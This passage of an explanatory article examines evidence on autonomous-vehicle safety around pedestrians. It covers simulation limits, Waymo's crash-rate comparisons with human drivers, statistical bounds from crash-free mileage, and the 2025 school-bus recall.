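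The simulated cars can also stop almost instantly, which real cars can't. Every tenth of a second, the policy sets how far the vehicle moves, up to 2 m. A car travelling at 25 mph moves 1.1 m in one step and can move almost nothing in the next. A real car braking at 7 m/s² would need another 8.9 m to stop. A policy trained this way doesn't have to learn to brake early, which is the main thing it would need to learn for pedestrians.

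The reward is a poor fit for pedestrian safety too. Suppose a vehicle can reach its goal in time only by risking a collision that lasts one step, with probability p. Driving on scores 1 − 0.75 × p on average, while stopping short of the goal scores 0, so driving on scores higher even when a collision is certain (0.25 points). A longer collision loses more points, and the pull towards the original policy may discourage such driving, but these values would be unacceptable for an encounter with a child. The success rate has the same weakness, because a collision doesn't end the run and a vehicle that hits another can still reach its goal.

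Wang and colleagues present NOMAD as a way to adapt a driving policy to a new city without collecting local driving data, and they say it doesn't show that the policy is ready for real roads. They list local driving culture among the things a map doesn't capture well. Engineers could add simulated pedestrians, but they couldn't create them by copying the driving policy, as NOMAD does for other vehicles. They would need a separate model of how people cross, and making it realistic for Singapore would require recordings of people crossing there.

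Traffic in the tests was light, with a median of three vehicles per scene, and copies of the policy drove all the moving ones. When the other vehicles instead followed their recorded paths and didn't react, NOMAD's success rate fell but stayed far above the original policy's. Pedestrians would probably be a harder test than recorded cars because they can change direction much faster.

### How companies enter a new city

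Waymo, which funds Wang's research, still relies on local driving data. Wang and colleagues say the usual procedure is to record people driving in the new city and then train the existing driving policy further on those recordings. Their example is Tokyo, where Waymo began in 2025 with human drivers operating its test rides.

Waymo says that in a new city it compares its software's performance with a proven baseline, then refines the software for local conditions. Comparing first is sensible because it can show which local differences matter before engineers change anything. The comparison works best for common events, such as lane changes and stops at traffic lights. A few weeks of driving may include very few children running out from behind parked cars, so the software could match the baseline with little or no testing in the situations that matter most.

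Wayve, a British company that develops end-to-end driving software, has taken its system to many more cities and published an account, *The AI-500 Roadshow*, in 2025. As Wang and colleagues summarise it, a large model can drive without local training in a city that resembles those in its training data, but needs local recordings where traffic patterns are distinctly different. That agrees with the SparseDrive results, in which local data brought the largest improvement. The summary does not explain how a company can tell in advance whether a city is similar enough, and people in two cities with nearly identical roads might behave very differently at crosswalks.

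Tesla similarly says that its system works in most markets but improves with country-specific training. Musk's remark about region-specific parameters is consistent with this. However, Tesla's claim that the system "works" means less when a driver is responsible for correcting it, as is the case everywhere outside the company's robotaxi zones.

A successful supervised drive is weak evidence that the car could drive safely without the supervisor. Suppose the software fails to yield once in every 1,000 encounters with pedestrians. A demonstration drive with 50 encounters would have a 95% chance of passing without a failure. A driverless fleet with 10,000 encounters a day would fail to yield about ten times daily.

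Even when a supervisor intervenes, engineers may not know whether the car would have stopped by itself, because a careful supervisor brakes as soon as the car seems slow to react to a pedestrian. Engineers can rerun the moment in simulation, but the result then depends on how realistically the simulated pedestrian behaves.

Before the software takes control, engineers can do a simpler check by running it on recordings of a local human driver. They can search for moments when the driver slowed for a pedestrian but the software planned to continue. This check has the limits of any open-loop test, and it would also miss cases where the human was careless. But it focuses on moments that an average path error hides, and it could reveal a local crossing habit while a person is still braking.

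## What the road record shows and how much it can prove

The crash record of a driverless service is a test of its sensors, software and brakes working together around real pedestrians. Waymo has published the longest such record. According to its safety data page, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026 and had been in seven crashes that injured a pedestrian. Waymo estimates that average human drivers would have been in 93 such crashes over the same distance. Its rate was 0.026 crashes per million miles, 93% lower than the estimated human rate of 0.34.

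### Where the human figure comes from

The estimate of 93 is based on state records of police-reported crashes and miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo counts only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, excluding freeways. It then raises the injury figures, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall from 93 to about 63, but Waymo's rate would still be 89% lower.

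The second adjustment is for location. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles in a city's centre and two in its suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving in the centre. Their average across the city is then three. If a robotaxi fleet does three quarters of its driving in the centre, average human drivers with the same mix of driving would have five. A fleet with one crash per million miles has a rate 67% lower than the city average and 80% lower than the adjusted figure. The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison, and Waymo uses a version of it that divides each city into small cells.

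*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in a peer-reviewed journal. According to Waymo, the study found 92% fewer pedestrian injury crashes than the human benchmark over 56.7 million miles. The result has changed little as the mileage has grown almost fivefold, although the new total includes the old miles.

Seven crashes is a small count, so chance could have affected it. Waymo calculates its intervals from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. By that method, a count of seven is compatible with a long-run average between 2.8 and 14.4. That range implies a reduction of about 84% to 97% from the 93 expected crashes, if the benchmark is right.

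### Results by city

Waymo's results for each city cover crashes that injured anyone, including people in cars. The rates below are per million miles.

| Area | Driverless miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
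| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

These rates are weak evidence about braking for pedestrians, because about half of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions between vehicles. Splitting the seven pedestrian crashes among five cities would not add much evidence. At the average human rate, drivers would injure pedestrians in about three crashes over Atlanta's 8.6 million miles. Even if Waymo had none there, a fleet with the same crash rate as human drivers would also have none about one time in twenty.

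The biggest gap in the evidence on unfamiliar neighbourhoods is that the comparison has no separate figure for the first months in a newly opened district. Its totals cover five areas, while Waymo now serves 15 cities, and most of the miles come from places where Waymo has driven for years.

### Objections to the comparison

Waymo collects the data and chooses the benchmark. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that aggregate safety dashboards can be publicity that plays down unusual cases and minor incidents, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Waymo replies that federal rules require it to report these crashes and that anyone can download its data and repeat the analysis.

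For *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers at IIHS, the insurers' research body, did their own analysis of the crash reports that companies filed from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, then judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of the rest to the police. Waymo's driverless cars were in 64 of those crashes over about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The method probably favours the human drivers, because their figure includes only crashes that somebody actually reported.

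The IIHS study supports Waymo's main claim, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on the method. In San Francisco, IIHS found a 35% reduction, while Waymo reports 90%. IIHS counted crashes that caused only property damage as well as those with injuries, and its data end in 2024. Waymo also raises its benchmark to account for unreported injuries and for the districts where its cars drive most. It is unclear how much each difference contributes to the gap. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than that of human drivers, but over only about 555,000 miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. At the human average for the study's four cities, that distance would produce about two crashes, so the Austin result is very weak evidence.

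Other critics, Infobae reports, object that the human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars, so the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. That braking is not enough to explain the pedestrian result, since IIHS credits it with a 27% reduction in pedestrian crashes, far short of 93%. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, also compared Waymo's insurance claims with those for recent human-driven cars. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than the recent cars and 92% fewer than all human-driven cars, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

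Neither comparison isolates sober, attentive drivers. Waymo says their crash rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many miles they drive. To match Waymo, these drivers would have to injure pedestrians at about a thirteenth of the average rate. Careful drivers are surely better than average, but a gap that large would be surprising.

The objection about selected streets is harder to answer. Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The location adjustment accounts for some districts being more dangerous than others, but it can't correct for a car taking the easier streets within a district, or for the time of day, because the public mileage data are annual averages. More importantly, the adjustment makes the comparison fair for the streets Waymo has chosen to serve, but provides no information about streets the company judged its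 cars weren't ready for.

### What other companies publish

Tesla, Zoox and the other operators must also report crashes to NHTSA, but not the miles they drive. According to IIHS, only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate the other operators' national crash rates. IIHS attributed ten police-reportable crashes to Zoox. That would be more than twice the human rate in the study if Zoox had driven one million miles, but about an eighth of it if Zoox had driven 20 million. The study period ended before Tesla opened its robotaxi service, so the study provides no evidence about Tesla's robotaxis.

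*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which does not require mileage data. This can show whether pedestrian collisions make up a larger share of a company's crashes than of human drivers' crashes. But the share can fall while the danger to pedestrians grows, if other crashes increase faster.

California has had better data. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used mileage reported to the state's utilities regulator to compare two robotaxi companies in San Francisco, Waymo and Cruise, with human ride-hail drivers. Waymo crashed less often per mile than the human drivers, while Cruise crashed significantly more often. Because two driverless services in the same city had such different crash rates, Waymo's record is a poor guide to how safe a Tesla or a Zoox is.

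### How much a clean record proves

When a service opens in a new city, its first good news is usually that nothing has happened. Suppose the cars injure pedestrians at an average rate of r crashes per mile. The chance of driving n miles without any such crash is

P = e^(−r·n)

The highest rate that a clean record fails to rule out, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%. Solving e^(−r·n) = 0.05 gives r = 2.996/n, or roughly

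upper bound = 3/n

One million miles without a pedestrian injury crash rule out only crash rates above three per million miles, nearly nine times the human benchmark. A car as dangerous as the average human driver would have a 71% chance of completing its first million miles without injuring a pedestrian.

The same formula gives the number of clean miles a company needs to support a stronger claim. For deaths, the calculation uses the national rate, which was 2.3 pedestrian deaths per billion miles in 2022, when Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles and about 7,500 pedestrians died in traffic.

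| Claim about pedestrians | Rate to exclude, per million miles | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes no more frequent than for average humans | 0.34 | 8.8 million |
| Injury crashes no more frequent than Waymo's average | 0.026 | 116 million |
| Deaths no more frequent than the US average | 0.0023 | 1.3 billion |

If the calculation used 7,000 deaths a year instead of 7,500, the required distance would be 1.4 billion miles instead of 1.3 billion. A single death during the test miles would raise it to about 2 billion, because the upper bound on the death rate after one death in n miles is 4.7/n. Waymo's fleet added about 50 million miles between March and June 2026. At that pace, driving 1.3 billion miles would take more than six years, and a fleet in a single new city could not cover that distance in a useful time.

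The national rate is also an imperfect standard because it includes freeways and empty rural roads, where few people walk. Human drivers probably kill more pedestrians per mile on city streets, so a company could show that its cars match human drivers there with fewer miles. If the city rate were three times the national one, about 430 million miles without a pedestrian death would be enough. Waymo says it has driven too few miles to draw a conclusion about deaths in the areas it serves, and it counts deaths together with serious injuries.

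### Borrowing evidence from other cities

Any early claim about safety in a new city depends on evidence from elsewhere, because the cars haven't yet driven enough miles there. It is reasonable to treat miles driven in Phoenix as if they had been driven in Boston only if the same car and software would have about the same crash rate in both cities.

Waymo's figures by city partly support this assumption. Human injury-crash rates in the five areas differ by a factor of 3.4, while Waymo's differ by a factor of only 1.7. The reduction relative to human drivers is much less stable, at 65% in Los Angeles and 90% in San Francisco. Each figure is based on more than 50 Waymo crashes, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. A company that promised its average reduction in the next city could be far off even if its cars drove as well as before.

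A compromise is to treat the new city like a street with few recorded trips, and use the rate in other cities as the starting value. Insurers call this credibility weighting. If the rate elsewhere is 0.026 per million miles and the company gives it the weight of m million miles, then after n million local miles with s pedestrian injury crashes the estimate is

rate = (0.026 × m + s) / (m + n)

Suppose the cars injure one pedestrian in their first million miles. With m = 10, the estimate rises to 0.11 injuries per million miles, more than four times the starting value. With m = 100, it rises only to 0.036. The company using m = 10 would have reason to suspend the service and investigate, while the company using m = 100 might carry on after the same injury.

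How much weight to give the record from existing cities depends on how much the rate usually changes from one city to another, and five cities are too few to measure that well for pedestrians. A large weight is easier to defend for a suburb next to the existing area, with the same cars, speed limits and weather, but hard to defend where an important condition, such as snow, is new. Waymo says the cities in its comparison have no appreciable snowfall, so their miles contain almost no evidence about pedestrians on snowy streets.

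Pooling also combines miles driven by different versions of the software. Waymo acknowledges this and defends it as normal practice in road-safety research, since splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each part. But a new version can introduce a fault that does not appear in data from earlier versions, as happened with school buses in 2025.

### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Children may be crossing in front of the bus, where an approaching driver can't see them. From May to 11 November 2025, Waymo's cars passed stopped buses six times in Atlanta, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). In a letter that NHTSA has published, the Austin school district counted 19 violations in the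 first months of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one, the car drove on moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

Waymo's cars hit nobody in these incidents, so none of them counts against the company in its crash comparison.

NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after an incident in Atlanta the month before. According to NHTSA, a Waymo car stopped beside a school bus, then drove around the front of it, close to students who were getting off. ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* reported that Waymo said the car had approached from an angle where the bus's lights and stop sign were not visible.

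In December Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles and gave a different explanation. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the cars had long had a feature that keeps them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the road.

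On this account, the car had recognised the bus and correctly begun to stop. The fault came from combining a new prediction method with an old priority, and the release went to the whole fleet. That makes unfamiliar streets an unlikely cause, although the reports came from two of Waymo's newer cities. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film passing cars, so the district could count violations that might go unnoticed elsewhere.

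Waymo's explanation is probably incomplete. Waymo says the behaviour began with the August release. The first known case from that release was on 22 September, but Atlanta's reports go back to May. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, while the two districts had counted 26 incidents by 5 December, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. Some incidents may not have led to a citation, but others may have had a different cause.

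### Whether the fix held

Waymo installed its correction between 5 and 17 November 2025, before it announced the recall. The new software no longer prioritises keeping out of the way over waiting for the bus. Waymo didn't specify in its filing whether engineers retrained a network or rewrote a rule. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports that the company also worked with the Austin district to record different patterns of bus lights. This suggests that Waymo considered recognising the lights a possible problem too.

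Austin's count of violations rose from 20 on 5 December to 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. If two of those six weeks were holidays, that is about one violation per school week, compared with 1.5 in the autumn. The numbers are too small to show whether the correction had any effect. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while school buses were picking up and dropping off students.

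The immediate cause of one of the later cases was a person's mistake. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo with nobody aboard stopped for a bus in Austin and sent the company's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles passed the same bus. The software had stopped the car and requested help, but it wouldn't have needed help if it could reliably recognise flashing bus lights.

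On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the agency did so because "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date of 17 November 2025. That compares numbers of incidents, and the rate may still have fallen, because the period since the remedy is almost a year long, Waymo's fleet has been driving more miles, and people have been watching for violations. But the remedy clearly did not end the problem, and NHTSA has yet to establish what caused the later incidents.

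Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters. If that covers roughly 20 school weeks in Austin, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.15 citations a week, a tenth of the rate in autumn 2025. That would be good evidence of a real improvement, provided the cameras and police were still catching violations as before and Waymo's cars were meeting as many buses. It would also mean that the cars' behaviour improved several months after the recall remedy, through later changes that Waymo has not described publicly.

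The case also shows that a long safety record gives little assurance against new faults. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, a month before the software release that the company blames for the fault.

### Simulation and near misses

Simulation can test situations that are too rare or dangerous to wait for. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the software avoids many deadly human errors. The test can't reveal errors that only the software makes, because it includes only crashes that humans had. Rerunning the school-bus encounters on each new release would be a good way to catch that fault if it returned, but engineers could write that test only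 after they knew about it.

Near misses on real streets provide evidence sooner than severe crashes do. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) argues that minor events are much more frequent than severe ones, so a company needs fewer miles to measure their rate. At the time, Waymo's cars had driven 6.1 million miles with trained operators aboard, enough to detect moderate to large differences in minor collisions but not in serious ones.

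Suppose a company's cars have 200 near misses with pedestrians for every crash that injures one. At Waymo's average injury rate, that is about five near misses per million miles. If the cars had 15 in their first million miles in a new city, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, and the company would have a warning before anyone was hurt. If the company tracked only injuries, there would be a 93% chance of seeing none in those million miles, even if the danger had tripled.

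The warning could have more than one cause. People in the new city may step out more often, in which case the car may be braking as well as ever. Or the car may be detecting them later. Engineers can tell which is happening by measuring how far away the car was when it first detected each pedestrian and how hard it then had to brake. The ratio of near misses to injuries may also differ in the new city. If traffic is faster there, there could be more injuries for the same number of near misses.

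A more serious weakness is that a car can log a near miss only with a person it has detected. If the detector misses a woman in a wheelchair and the car passes half a metre from her, the log may contain no trace of it. An independent record would fill that gap. In Austin, the school district's cameras filmed every car that passed a school bus, whether or not the car's software had recognised the bus. Fixed cameras at a few busy crossings could provide a similar record for pedestrians in the first weeks of a new service.
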